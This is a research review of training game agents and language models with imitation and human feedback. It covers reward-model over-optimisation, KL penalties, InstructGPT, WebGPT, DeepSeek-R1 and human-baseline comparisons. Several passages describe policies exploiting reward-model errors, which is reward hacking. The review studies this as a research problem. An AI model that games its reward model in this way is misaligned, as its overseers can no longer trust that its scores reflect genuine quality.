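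Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores and less over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. A KL penalty made the policy settle at a smaller divergence but did not raise the gold score at any given divergence, so its effect was much like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings. Their algorithm also limited how much the policy could change in each update, which restrained even the runs without a KL penalty.

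Stopping early is still useful, but it requires knowing when to stop. Gao and colleagues could find the peak by tracking the gold score. With human judges, finding it means asking people to evaluate the policy repeatedly during training, because the reward model's score keeps rising past that point.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends these findings to methods that train the policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Over-optimisation happened there too, and the same formula fitted how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's responses. But a simple quadratic curve in *d* fitted about as well, so the rise and fall is better established than its exact shape.

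Gao and colleagues found no neat rule for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their mathematical model, each possible response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ. A policy whose KL divergence from the starting policy is at most *K* can then gain no more than

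$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}},$$

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *p* is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The second term arises because *M* comparisons can involve at most 2*M* responses, and the expected maximum of *n* normal draws grows only like √(2 ln *n*). Letting the policy move further than this term allows brings no more true reward, but it does bring more opportunity to exploit errors.

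The allowed divergence should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Increasing the comparisons from a thousand to a million justifies about twice the divergence but raises the largest possible gain by only about 40%.

To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons from a language model with 70 billion parameters. They used each reward model to pick the best of up to 8,192 responses, and recorded the highest true reward this achieved. For their smallest reward model, the square root of the logarithm explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks and the plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so those results hardly distinguish the two. But the proposed rule fit significantly better for the two larger reward models. It also held up fairly well when simulated noise changed about a third of the labels.

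None of these tests used human judges, and Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing responses without training a policy. Their theory also assumes that all comparisons are collected before the policy changes. In Atari, the annotator labelled behaviour that the agent had only just learned, and such labels could support a larger change in the policy than the same number of labels collected at the start.

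### How far reinforcement learning moves by itself

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) makes the success of the game agents with little or no KL penalty less surprising. The researchers trained a language model on mathematics, science questions and using software tools, and a robot policy on picking up a can in simulation. Some copies learned from example answers or actions through supervised training, and others learned by reinforcement learning with a reward for success and no KL penalty. The researchers then tested older skills, such as the robot's ability to open and close drawers.

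At the same level of performance on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved the older skills much better. It also moved the policy less, as measured by KL divergence on the new task. This divergence predicted how much a network forgot, accounting for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in the language models.

The image experiment suggests why. A network was shown a handwritten digit and had to name any even digit if it was even, or any odd digit if it was odd. Supervised training made the network copy arbitrarily chosen correct answers. Reinforcement learning rewarded every correct answer, so the network could keep the ones it already preferred. When Shenfeld and colleagues chose the supervised answers to be as close as possible to the network's original preferences, the network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning.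 How far training moves the network's behaviour therefore seems to matter more than the training method.

This is not a reason to drop an imitation loss. The supervised training in these experiments pulled the network towards new answers, whereas the Playhouse agents kept imitating the recordings they had started from. Nor does it make a KL penalty unnecessary in general. Once an agent always succeeds, a success reward gives it little reason to change further, but a learned reward often has no such maximum. In Gao and colleagues' experiments without a penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. An agent is also less likely to stay close to its starting behaviour when the task requires a long series of new skills, as making a diamond pickaxe in Minecraft did.

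### What restraint costs

An imitation loss can lower an agent's score, but a strong enough reward can overcome the pull to imitate. In Enduro, agents that kept imitating the weak demonstrator scored about a quarter less than agents without demonstrations, but still nearly twice as much as the demonstrator. The second tower-building agent in the Playhouse also outscored people, even though its training included imitating them.

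In Montezuma's Revenge, the agents never approached the demonstrator's score, so removing the imitation loss took away guidance they still needed. Whether staying close to the demonstrations limits an agent's performance therefore depends less on how good the demonstrations are in absolute terms than on whether the agent can already do better than the demonstrator. That can change during training and differ between parts of the same task.

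Human-like behaviour may also be worth keeping for its own sake, even if the agent scores lower. A game designer may want computer-controlled characters to move like players, and people may find it easier to work beside a robot whose movements they can predict. But imitation preserves hesitation and bad habits along with style. If a judge dislikes them, the judge's feedback has to be strong enough to overcome the agent's tendency to copy the recordings.

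If an agent is meant to improve on people, the case for keeping it close to human behaviour is strongest when there are few judgements and the reward model has been trained on little behaviour. The constraint can loosen as people judge more of what the agent does, though the Atari results suggest that no single schedule will suit every task. A more selective method could drop the imitation loss only where the reward model predicts more reward for the agent's own action than for the demonstrator's. But the reward model would also give higher scores to actions that exploit its errors, so people would still need to check the cases where the agent departs from the recordings.

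## Do language models show the same pattern?

A language model is also a policy. Its observation is the text so far, and its action is the choice of the next token (a word or part of a word). Developers usually train language models in the same order as the game agents, first by imitation and then on human judgements, but the imitation has two parts.

### Broad and narrow imitation

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a vast collection of text. The loss is the same as in behavioural cloning, with the writer's next token in place of the demonstrator's action. The imitation is very broad because the writers had many different purposes. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, give an example from GPT-3, an OpenAI model that had only been pretrained. They asked it to turn a recipe for stuffed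 zucchini into a shopping list, but it continued the recipe with a baking time.

Supervised fine-tuning is a narrower kind of imitation than pretraining. People write good responses to a sample of prompts, and the model trains to predict them. Reinforcement learning follows, using a reward model trained on people's comparisons of responses. For the largest model that Ouyang and colleagues trained, pretraining took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computation, supervised fine-tuning took 4.9, and reinforcement learning took 60, so pretraining accounted for over 98% of the total.

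Language models are only partly comparable to game agents. Developers can give a language model exactly the same prompt again, which was not practical with a Playhouse episode. Until the model uses a tool, the only thing that changes between one action and the next is the text it has written.

A language model usually gets one reward, when its response is complete. Raters don't mark the sentence where an answer went wrong, the way Playhouse raters marked the moment when a robot dropped something, so the training algorithm has to estimate how much each token contributed to the reward. This is easier with short responses, and developers can count the final reward in full at every token. With the Playhouse discount factor of 0.96, the first token of a 48-token summary would get only about 15% of that reward.

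### Summaries of Reddit posts

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained OpenAI models to summarise posts from the discussion site Reddit. They first fine-tuned pretrained models on about 123,000 posts to predict the short summaries that the posters had written. Hired labellers then compared pairs of summaries, mostly written by models, and the researchers trained a reward model on nearly 65,000 of these comparisons. Reinforcement learning started from the fine-tuned model, with a KL penalty for moving away from it.

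"Learning to summarize from human feedback" used a separate network for the critic and started it from the reward model's weights. In a shared network, the critic's early updates could partly destroy what the policy had learned from imitation. Uchendu and colleagues later ran into a similar problem with robots.

Labellers gave the top mark, 7 out of 7, to 20% of summaries from the fine-tuned model with 6.7 billion parameters and to 23% of writers' summaries of their own texts, so imitation had roughly matched the quality of the people it imitated. After reinforcement learning, 45% of the model's summaries got the top mark. In direct comparisons, the summaries' greater length accounted for about a third of the gain over imitation.

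Labellers also preferred the trained model's summaries to the authors' own about 70% of the time, or 65% after a correction for length. Even a model with 1.3 billion parameters won 61% of the time after training on judgements, while a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate, won 43%. But the authors were posting on Reddit, and nobody had told them what the labellers would look for, so the result does not show that the model could beat a careful writer with the same instructions.

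Collecting the comparisons took thousands of hours. Stiennon and colleagues say that a fair test would have required people to spend similar time writing high-quality demonstrations, but they could not collect that many. The Playhouse study also lacks this test, so neither study shows whether judging was the best use of people's time.

### Answering questions with a web browser

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes a language model that resembles the game agents more closely, because it acts in an environment it does not control. The model receives a question and a text version of a web page. It can search, follow links, scroll and save quotations, and then it writes an answer with references. GPT-3 had not learned the commands for these actions, so people recorded about 6,000 demonstrations for it to imitate. They also made about 21,500 comparisons of answers, about 16,000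 of which were used to train the reward model.

The researchers used the reward model in two ways. First, they trained the clone further with reinforcement learning, and people preferred the resulting answers to the original clone's 58% of the time. Second, they left the clone unchanged, had it answer each question 64 times and kept the answer with the highest predicted reward. People preferred these answers to the clone's ordinary ones 68% of the time. Combining the two methods brought little further benefit.

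Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons. With 64 attempts, the clone can visit many more pages, and the reward model can choose among the answers based on what each attempt found. Reinforcement learning also makes the policy's behaviour less varied, so extra attempts help less. The gain from reinforcement learning also depended on how well the clone was tuned, and careful tuning closed much of the gap they had first seen.

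Their measurements allow a rough estimate of what more demonstrations would have achieved. Each doubling of the demonstrations raised the clone's predicted reward by about 0.13. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a win rate of 58% corresponds to a reward difference of ln(0.58/0.42), or 0.32. If the trend continued, the clone would need about 5.6 times as many demonstrations, or some 34,000, to match reinforcement learning. Judging therefore probably took less time than collecting the extra demonstrations would have, unless a comparison took much longer than a demonstration. This estimate extrapolates well beyond the recorded data and treats the reward model's scores as human preferences.

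The best system's answers won 56% of comparisons with the demonstrators' answers and 69% of comparisons with the highest-voted answers on Reddit. The comparison with the demonstrators is more informative because they used the same browser as the system, under similar instructions. However, the system chose its best answer from 64 attempts, while each demonstrator wrote only one. The system did worse than people on questions designed to exploit common misconceptions.

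### Following instructions

Ouyang and colleagues applied the full sequence to a much wider range of requests, such as writing stories, brainstorming and answering questions. Their system, InstructGPT, began as GPT-3. About 40 contractors wrote responses to roughly 13,000 prompts and ranked models' responses to 33,000. Most of the prompts came from customers using an earlier version trained only on demonstrations. Most of the ranked responses came from models with only supervised fine-tuning, so people mainly judged behaviour learned by imitation, as in the Playhouse.

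Contractors ranked between four and nine responses at a time. A ranking of nine gives 36 pairs, but the pairs are far from independent. Nine responses have only 362,880 possible orders, so the whole ranking carries at most 18.5 bits. When the researchers shuffled the pairs together as separate examples, the reward model overfitted after one pass through the data. They fixed this by training on all the pairs from a prompt at once.

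In the best-known result, labellers preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. That gain includes the effect of supervised fine-tuning, so the effect of adding judgements is clearer from a comparison with the largest supervised model, which InstructGPT beat 73% of the time. Labellers who had produced no training data had similar preferences, so the model had not simply learned its trainers' tastes.

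Reinforcement learning also weakened some skills the models already had. The table gives scores for the largest models on three public tests, with a few worked examples in each prompt.

| Test | GPT-3 | After reinforcement learning | With continued pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (SQuADv2) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Questions that need counting or arithmetic (DROP) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
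| French to English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

For the last column, the researchers kept training on ordinary pretraining text during reinforcement learning, much as the Playhouse agents kept imitating people. In a test on the smallest model, a KL penalty 100 times stronger than usual did not restore the lost skills.

Ouyang and colleagues mostly compared models with one another, so the 73% does not measure performance against people. A model can improve greatly on imitation and still do worse than people. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), human evaluators preferred InstructGPT's summaries to human-written ones 35% of the time, compared with 19% for GPT-3's. Stiennon and colleagues' much higher figure came from a model trained specifically to summarise, and the human summaries in the two studies may have differed in quality.

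### Does a better imitator make a better final model?

Ouyang and colleagues found that the imitation loss poorly predicted even the quality of the imitator. The loss on demonstrations held back from training began to rise after one pass through the data, but people's ratings kept improving with further passes. The researchers therefore trained their supervised models for 16 passes and chose the final versions by the reward model's score.

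They started reinforcement learning from versions of these models trained with only two passes through the demonstrations, mixed with 10% pretraining text. They also tried one pass, and mixtures with 0% or 50% pretraining text. The 10% mixture did slightly better, but the final ratings did not seem to depend much on the choice. This suggests that small improvements in a fine-tuned model may disappear during later training.

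The test was narrow because all the versions came from the same pretrained model and the same demonstrations. A more direct test would rank many different fine-tuned models by score and check whether the ranking stayed the same after reinforcement learning. Sun and colleagues' robot experiments give some reason to expect that it would sometimes change, because clones with similar first-attempt success improved by different amounts.

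### Training without written examples

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek tested whether a model needs supervised fine-tuning at all. The researchers suspected that human patterns of reasoning might limit what a model would try. R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, while R1 first trained on a few thousand written examples.

Programs computed R1-Zero's reward by checking the final answers to mathematics problems and running the code for coding problems on test cases. The model also received a reward for following a short instruction in the prompt to separate its reasoning from its answer. The researchers avoided learned reward models for these problems because they had found that large-scale training tends to exploit such models.

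The model answered each question 16 times, and the training algorithm compared each answer's reward *r<sub>i</sub>* with the others:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}.$$

Training makes an answer more likely if *A<sub>i</sub>* is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1, and the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so *A<sub>i</sub>* is about 1.73 for each correct answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. If all 16 are wrong, they all earn the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the question.

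R1-Zero therefore still depended on the broad imitation of pretraining, although it skipped narrow imitation. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts will have at least one success in about 15% of such groups. A model with random weights would almost never have any. The pretrained model already solved 15.6% of problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, and reinforcement learning raised this to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor. During training, its responses became much longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried alternative approaches.

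It also had faults that the reward did not penalise. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, and it was weak at writing and general questions. DeepSeek trained R1 in four stages to correct this:

1. The model imitated a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning.
2. It practised reasoning problems with checkable answers, and earned an extra reward for keeping to one language.
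3. It generated many responses, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the best of them together with other kinds of text. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that has since been updated, puts the total at about 800,000 examples.
4. It practised again on a wider range of prompts, with checkable rewards for reasoning and reward models for other requests.

Rewarding R1 for using one language slightly lowered its performance, but DeepSeek kept the reward because people find the output easier to read. Comparing R1 with R1-Zero does not isolate the effect of the few thousand starting examples, because R1 also had much more supervised training later.

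A strong pretrained model can thus learn to solve checkable problems without supervised fine-tuning, but this does not work equally well in every area. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, note that open-source projects on coding and visual reasoning usually start from fine-tuned models. Reinforcement learning directly on a pretrained model has been unstable in those areas and brought limited gains.

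### New abilities or more reliable ones

R1-Zero may have improved because reinforcement learning taught it to solve problems that were beyond the pretrained model, or because it now regularly produces solutions that the pretrained model found only occasionally. Yue and colleagues argue for the second explanation.

They compared pretrained models with versions that other groups had trained on checkable answers. They let each model try a problem many times and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was correct, the same kind of measure that Sun and colleagues used for robots. The trained versions did better on the first attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the pretrained models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark. On the Minerva benchmark, a pretrained model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts.

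This can happen if training makes a model succeed reliably on some problems but almost always fail on others, as longer cloning did with Sun and colleagues' robots. Suppose a pretrained model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and after training it solves one 90% of the time and never solves the other. Its average success rate on the first attempt rises from 5% to 45%. But given 128 attempts at each problem, the pretrained model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only one.

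Lucky guesses could inflate the pretrained models' scores, because wrong reasoning sometimes leads to the right answer. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning for some of the hardest problems. On a set of school-level problems, the pretrained model had found at least one valid argument for 24 of the 25 it had answered correctly, and the trained model for 23 of 25. An analysis of probabilities also suggested that the pretrained models could have produced the trained models' solutions.

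By contrast, models trained to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions could solve problems that their pretrained versions could not. Imitation can therefore teach a model skills it would be unlikely to find through practice.

Earlier systems, including AlphaGo and WebGPT, also lost variety during reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek's researchers, by contrast, describe self-checking and exploring alternatives as strategies that R1-Zero developed through reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues reply that long, reflective solutions already appear among a pretrained model's attempts. The title of a later paper, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), directly contradicts theirs. A curriculum is a planned sequence of training problems, usually from easier to harder.

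A curriculum might extend what a model can do by letting it learn separately the techniques that a harder problem combines. Suppose a problem requires two techniques, and the pretrained model uses each correctly once in a thousand attempts. It will use both correctly about once in a million attempts, so practice on this problem alone will almost never earn a reward. If the model first learns from easier problems to use each technique correctly half the time, it will solve the harder one in about a quarter of its attempts. By Yue and colleagues' measure this would be a new ability, since the pretrained model would rarely solve the problem even once in 1,000 attempts. If training used only a fixed set of hard questions, the same problem would probably look unsolvable.

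Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an ability. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that a program typing at random would eventually write a correct solution, given enough attempts. They consider 128 or 1,024 attempts a realistic limit. But somebody asking a question usually wants one answer and may have no way to find the correct one among 128. Raising the chance that the first answer is correct from 5% to 90% is a large practical gain for that person, whether or not the solution was new.

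The study is good evidence that the training methods it tested often made models more reliable but reduced the variety of their outputs. It does not establish a general limit on reinforcement learning. Its main mathematics tests used models with at most 32 billion parameters, and Yue and colleagues expect that longer training, better exploration and interaction over many steps could produce new abilities.

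### Where human judgements remain

Checkable rewards leave out qualities such as tone, usefulness and safety. DeepSeek used reward models to score these qualities in R1's final training stage, but only during the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training with reward models could lead R1 to exploit their errors.

Even the preferences about helpfulness came from an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, which compared each pair of responses four times, with the order randomised. The researchers kept 66,000 pairs in which the difference was clear. For safety, they used responses to 106,000 prompts, labelled safe or unsafe according to written guidelines. People thus influenced the reward partly by setting criteria for others to apply, instead of judging every response.

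R1 is one company's model from 2025, so it is not enough to determine how much the leading language models of 2026 depend on human judges. Checking a language model's labels against people's, as Nie and colleagues did for robots, saves less human time than DeepSeek's approach, but it can reveal where the labels differ.

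## How are these agents compared with people?

To judge an agent in a simulated house, a person has to give it instructions and watch what it does, which is too slow to repeat for every version of the agent. Researchers therefore rely on faster tests during development and check how well the results agree with live human judgements. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022), by the DeepMind team that built the Playhouse, reports this comparison for several tests.

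### From automatic scores to live sessions

The easiest measure to compute is the probability the agent assigns to people's actions in recordings held out from training. Most recorded actions are to do nothing, but the measure weights every action equally, so the grasp that lifts a cup off the table affects the average no more than a moment of standing still.

Scripted tasks, such as the Position test, use instructions from fixed templates and measure success more directly, without judges. However, they take a lot of effort to write. For a lifting task, someone must decide how high the object has to go and whether that height depends on the object. Writing a checker for an open question, such as what the agent is looking at, is harder still.

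In the Standardised Test Suite, people judge recordings of the agent. The simulator replays part of a session between two people and forces the agent through the original solver's actions, so that its memory holds the same history. At a chosen moment, often just after an instruction, the agent takes over and acts freely for a fixed time. Annotators then skip through the video and mark the first success or failure.

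The first suite had 160 scenarios, ten for each of 16 kinds of request. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses a harder set of 162, taken from sessions in which setters were trying to challenge the agent. Each agent attempts every scenario ten times, producing 1,620 videos to judge. The repeats help distinguish an agent that can do a task from one that succeeded once by luck.

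In a live session, a person acts as the setter for five minutes, gives 3.5 instructions on average and reports whether the agent succeeded. The team ran about 2,200 sessions, or roughly 180 hours, per agent.

| Measure | Human time per agent | Rank correlation with live judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of people's recorded actions | none | 0.46 |
| Scripted tasks | none, once written | 0.64 |
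| Standardised Test Suite (160 scenarios) | less than a sixth of live sessions | 0.81 |
| Live sessions | about 180 hours | the standard |

A rank correlation is 1 if two measures put the agents in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The published p-values imply that the first two correlations come from only about 19 agents. With so few agents, the 95% interval around 0.81 runs from roughly 0.56 to 0.92, so it is plausible but uncertain that the test suite has a higher correlation than scripted tasks.

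The harder suite may match live judgement less closely, since it was the only one of the three tests on which solvers trained with cloned setters did worse than those trained by setter replay. Both suites also leave out conversation, because the setter stands still once the agent takes over and cannot answer a question or accept an object.

Live sessions have faults too. Setters tend to give easier instructions to less capable agents, which makes weak agents look better than they are. The agent must also keep up with a person in real time, and the team's largest clone was too slow to take part.

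*Online Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a way to automate the setter's role. An AI judge joins the simulated world and talks and acts through the same interface as the agents there. It plans a test for each criterion, watches how the agent responds, and continues until it decides to stop or its budget runs out. This could make interactive testing much cheaper, but researchers would still need to check the judge's verdicts against people's.

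### When the test supplies the reward

The DeepMind team also trained an agent by reinforcement learning on six scripted tasks, using the program's verdicts as the reward. It did well on them, but people gave it poor scores on the 162 scenarios. The researchers conclude that such agents struggle to interact with people, although the evidence they cite comes from recorded scenarios rather than live sessions.

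The agent presumably could not handle the variety of people's requests. For example, one setter wrote, "Add the circular objects into the green bin in play room", which a template for placing one object next to another would not cover. Someone choosing between agents by their scripted scores could easily have picked the wrong one.

Scores on questions can also overstate how well an agent uses what it sees. On the original suite, a clone that received no images answered questions reasonably well, presumably by guessing common answers, but failed almost completely at physical instructions. A comparison with people needs a baseline like this one to show how much an agent can score without the ability being tested.

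### How close to people is 89%?

In live sessions, setters judged the agent trained on human judgements successful 89% of the time. The study describes this as 93% of the human level in two places and 92% in two others. A ratio near 92.5%, rounded differently, would explain both figures and imply that people succeeded about 96% of the time.

The agent fails more than twice as often as people do, at 11% compared with about 4%. If each verdict covers one instruction and failures are independent, the agent would complete four instructions in a row 63% of the time, compared with 85% for a person. For a household robot, the failure rate is probably more useful than the success rate, because someone has to deal with each failure.

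The gap is probably not due to chance. With the usual 2,200 sessions, setters would have given more than 7,000 instructions, enough to bring the sampling error below one percentage point. But setters adjust their instructions to the solver's ability. If they gave human solvers harder instructions than they gave the agent, the true gap is wider than the two rates suggest.

The judges' independence is also unclear. The study uses "raters" both for the people who marked training episodes and for those who judged live sessions, without saying whether the groups overlapped. If they did, the agent may have learned the preferences of the people who later judged it. Ouyang and colleagues tested for this problem in InstructGPT by bringing in labellers who had produced no training data.

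People's scores also depend heavily on the test. On the original suite, the average person scored about 73%, although experts could get close to 100%. The DeepMind researchers reviewed 100 human attempts that annotators had marked as failures. In 25 of them the player had not tried to do the task, in 19 the player was clumsy or inattentive, in 13 time ran out, and in two the controls failed. The other 41 were marked as failures because of how the annotators judged them: 11 were mistakes, 15 reflected very strict standards, and 15 involved ambiguous cases, such as an object that might be pink or off-white.

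If all 41 were really successes, the human average would rise to 84%. Leaving out the cases in which nobody attempted the task would raise it to 90%. Correcting only the human scores would be unfair, because the same annotators judged the agents, but the calculation shows how far the 73% may understate what people can do.

By this standard, DeepMind's best clone had already roughly matched the human average in May 2022, without training on human judgements. The later agent that outscored people at building towers was tested on the same kind of suite, so its result should be treated with similar caution.

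### Beating the demonstrator

Ibarz and colleagues claim "strictly superhuman performance" on two Atari games, Pong and Enduro, but the only human in the comparison was the game tester who had recorded the demonstrations, and the tester was weak at both games. In Pong, the score is the player's points minus the opponent's. The tester averaged −8 over three recordings, with a best result of 0, while the agent averaged 19, close to the maximum of 21. The agent would probably beat many people, but comparing it with a tester who trailed the game's built-in opponent doesn't show how many.

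They also use the word "superhuman" inconsistently. In Breakout, the agent's average score of 85 beat the tester's best score of 79, but Breakout is not on their list of superhuman results, perhaps because the agent's scores varied so much between runs.

Beating the demonstrator is still a good test of the narrower claim that reinforcement learning improved on imitation. A perfect copy of the tester would have scored −8 in Pong, so the improvement must have come from reinforcement learning. However, the synthetic annotator's labels came from the same game score used to compare the agent with the tester.

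In *Combining imitation and deep reinforcement learning to human-level performance*, Giammarino, Dunne and colleagues (2022) analysed 50 eight-minute foraging runs in which five people searched a virtual field for 325 coins. The people collected 244 coins on average. The researchers cloned a policy from each run, then trained it further by reinforcement learning, with coins as the reward. None of the 50 clones matched the human results before this training, but afterwards 78% of the policies beat the average person and 62% beat the person they had copied.

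The people played inside an MRI scanner with a button box and could only move forward or turn, while the agents could step in any of eight directions on a one-metre grid. The agents also received their exact coordinates and the direction of the nearest coin within eight metres, while people had to work out where they were from what they saw. The people had practised for 80 minutes the day before, and the agents trained for up to ten million steps.

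The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can raise a clone's score above its demonstrator's, but not how much of the agents' advantage came from easier controls and better information. Asking the same five people to play the grid version would help answer that.

### Judging tasks that have no score

The BASALT contests in Minecraft do not use programmed scores. The first, in 2021, had four tasks: finding a cave, making a scenic waterfall, penning animals without disrupting a village, and building a village house. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021), the organisers' proposal, allows any human feedback that contractors who know Minecraft could give after less than 30 minutes of extra instruction. The contest focuses on how well agents do the tasks and how little human feedback they need, whereas an earlier sister contest measured how much practice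 an agent needed to earn a known reward.

*Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes how the agents were judged. A contractor watched videos of two agents attempting the same task in the same world and chose the better attempt. Thousands of these comparisons were then converted into a score for each agent on each task using TrueSkill, a rating system similar to Elo that also estimates how uncertain each rating is.

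To combine the tasks, the organisers took each agent's rating on a task, subtracted the task's average rating and divided by its standard deviation, or by 1 if the standard deviation was less than 1. Without that minimum, trivial differences on a task where everybody failed could have decided the contest. The table shows the three winners and the cloned agent the organisers supplied as a starting point.

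| Entry | Main method | Cave | Waterfall | Animal pen | House | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAIROS | Cloned navigation with scripted routines | −0.23 | 2.81 | 0.15 | −0.06 | 0.67 |
| Obsidian | Imitation with practice in the game | 1.07 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.61 |
| NotYourRL | Imitation from demonstrations | 0.44 | 0.13 | 1.59 | 0.03 | 0.55 |
| Organisers' agent | Behavioural cloning | −0.26 | −0.43 | −0.04 | −0.12 | −0.21 |

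Ten teams entered all four tasks, and the organisers' simple clone outscored three of them. Each agent's TrueSkill score on a single task had an uncertainty of about 0.7, so its average over four tasks had an uncertainty of up to 0.35. The order of the top three could therefore be due to chance, but their lead over the clone probably is not.

All three winners relied on imitation. KAIROS used it to train a navigation policy and wrote scripts for much of the rest. Its program switched between the policy and the scripts using a classifier trained on about 82,000 labelled images, for example when the agent seemed to be inside a cave. Obsidian used an algorithm that learns the value of actions from demonstrations and practice, without human judgements. Its policy had a memory, which helped the agent stay beside its finished waterfall instead of wandering off.

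The NotYourRL team planned to use the method of Ibarz and colleagues but ran out of time to collect human judgements. Instead, it labelled clips automatically, ranking demonstrations above the agent's play, the agent's play above random play, and later clips above earlier ones. The reward model predicted these labels with over 80% accuracy on every task, but training on its rewards did not visibly improve the agent. The team submitted the policy trained by imitation alone.

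High accuracy was easy to achieve here, because a network can tell a person's play from a random agent's without learning what makes a good waterfall. The team expected real human judgements to work better. The 2021 results show how well imitation could do on these tasks, but they are weak evidence against the second stage, training on human judgements, because no winner used people's judgements of the agent's behaviour as a reward.

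The ratings in the table show only which agents were better than others, so the top-rated agent could still fail nearly every time. Shah and colleagues report that even on the cave task, which they had meant to be the easiest, the best entries succeeded far less often than people. Including recordings of people in the same matches would put agents and people on one scale, but readers would still need success rates to know how often either finishes the task. *BEDD* (2023), a dataset of BASALT demonstrations and evaluations, compares TrueSkill and Elo with analysing each agent individually.

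The next contest focused on fine-tuning large pretrained models with human feedback. According to *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (2023), the organisers again ranked the entries using human judgements and TrueSkill.

### Players with and without experience

Even experts can score surprisingly low in commercial games. In *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (2024), which describes the first SIMA agent, expert players succeeded at only 60% of a set of tasks in No Man's Sky. Some failed by doing something unnecessary first, such as opening the starship menu when told to recharge a mining beam. Judges also disagreed about ambiguous tasks, so a score of 100% may have been impossible.

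The agent succeeded 34% of the time, or 57% as often as the experts. But a version without language input succeeded 11% of the time. The agent closed 47% of the gap between that version and the experts, which is a better indication of how well it followed instructions.

The SIMA 2 tests use two kinds of human baseline. For games in the training set, the players had gained their experience by recording the project's training data. *SIMA 2* gives their scores with and without the agent's time limits, because some limits were as short as three seconds and players lost time to inattention, network delays and awkward controls. SIMA 2 came close to the human scores overall, but in combat people did much better without the limits. On multi-step tasks, people saw all the instructions at once, while the agent received each one after finishing the previous one. Five raters judged each video when a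 program could not.

For Minecraft and ASKA, which SIMA 2 had not trained on, the team recruited people who played video games but had never tried these two. They received written instructions on the controls and basic rules. People learn the basics of a new game within two or three tasks, so the team counted only first attempts. These attempts succeeded about 19% of the time on 16 Minecraft tasks and 32% on 25 ASKA tasks.

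Those percentages match three successes out of 16 and eight out of 25. If each task had only one attempt, the 95% interval for Minecraft would run from about 4% to 46%, too wide for a close comparison. The agent was also less new to Minecraft than the newcomers were, because SIMA 2's language model had learned a great deal about the game from its training data. ASKA is a fairer test in this respect because it came out only in 2024.

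The SIMA team warns against reading too much into these comparisons, because people more often failed by running out of time and the agent more often failed by exploring badly. Longer time limits might therefore help people more than the agent and widen a gap that now looks small.

### Acting like a person

An agent's success rate does not show how closely its behaviour resembles people's. Training on judgements made the Playhouse agent faster and more successful than the clone, but those gains do not mean that it also became more human-like.

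Tests of human-likeness usually follow Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a judge tries to tell a person from a machine. In *Navigates Like Me*, Milani, Juliani and colleagues (2023) studied how agents navigate to a goal in a video game. They collected hundreds of judgements from crowd workers who watched videos. The judges could not reliably distinguish the paper's new agent from a person, but they could distinguish the older agents used for comparison.

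Whether an agent passes such a test depends partly on the number of judgements. With 100 judgements, guessing gives between 40 and 60 correct answers about 95% of the time. If judges could identify the agent 55% of the time, a test of that size would miss the difference more than 80% of the time. The test also covers only the behaviour shown in the videos, so an agent that walks like a person might still talk or fight differently.

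Repeating these tests with every new agent takes a lot of human time. *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)* (2021) proposes training a model on human judgements to predict whether people would find new behaviour human-like. If developers trained agents to raise the score this model gives them, the agents could exploit its errors, as with any reward model.

The BASALT organisers tested human-likeness separately from success by showing judges pairs of videos and asking which agent acted more like a person. KAIROS won the prize for human-likeness as well as the main prize, despite its scripted routines. But the judges were choosing between agents, so the prize does not mean anyone would have mistaken KAIROS for a human player.

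### What a human baseline should report

A human baseline should include how many people took part, how many attempts they made, and how much their results differed. Fifty runs by five people give much less information about people in general than one run each by fifty people. If individuals' true success rates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the average of five people has a standard error of nearly 7 points, even if each person plays many times. The best players' scores also matter, because an agent that scored 80% on the Playhouse suite would have been above the average person but far below an expert.

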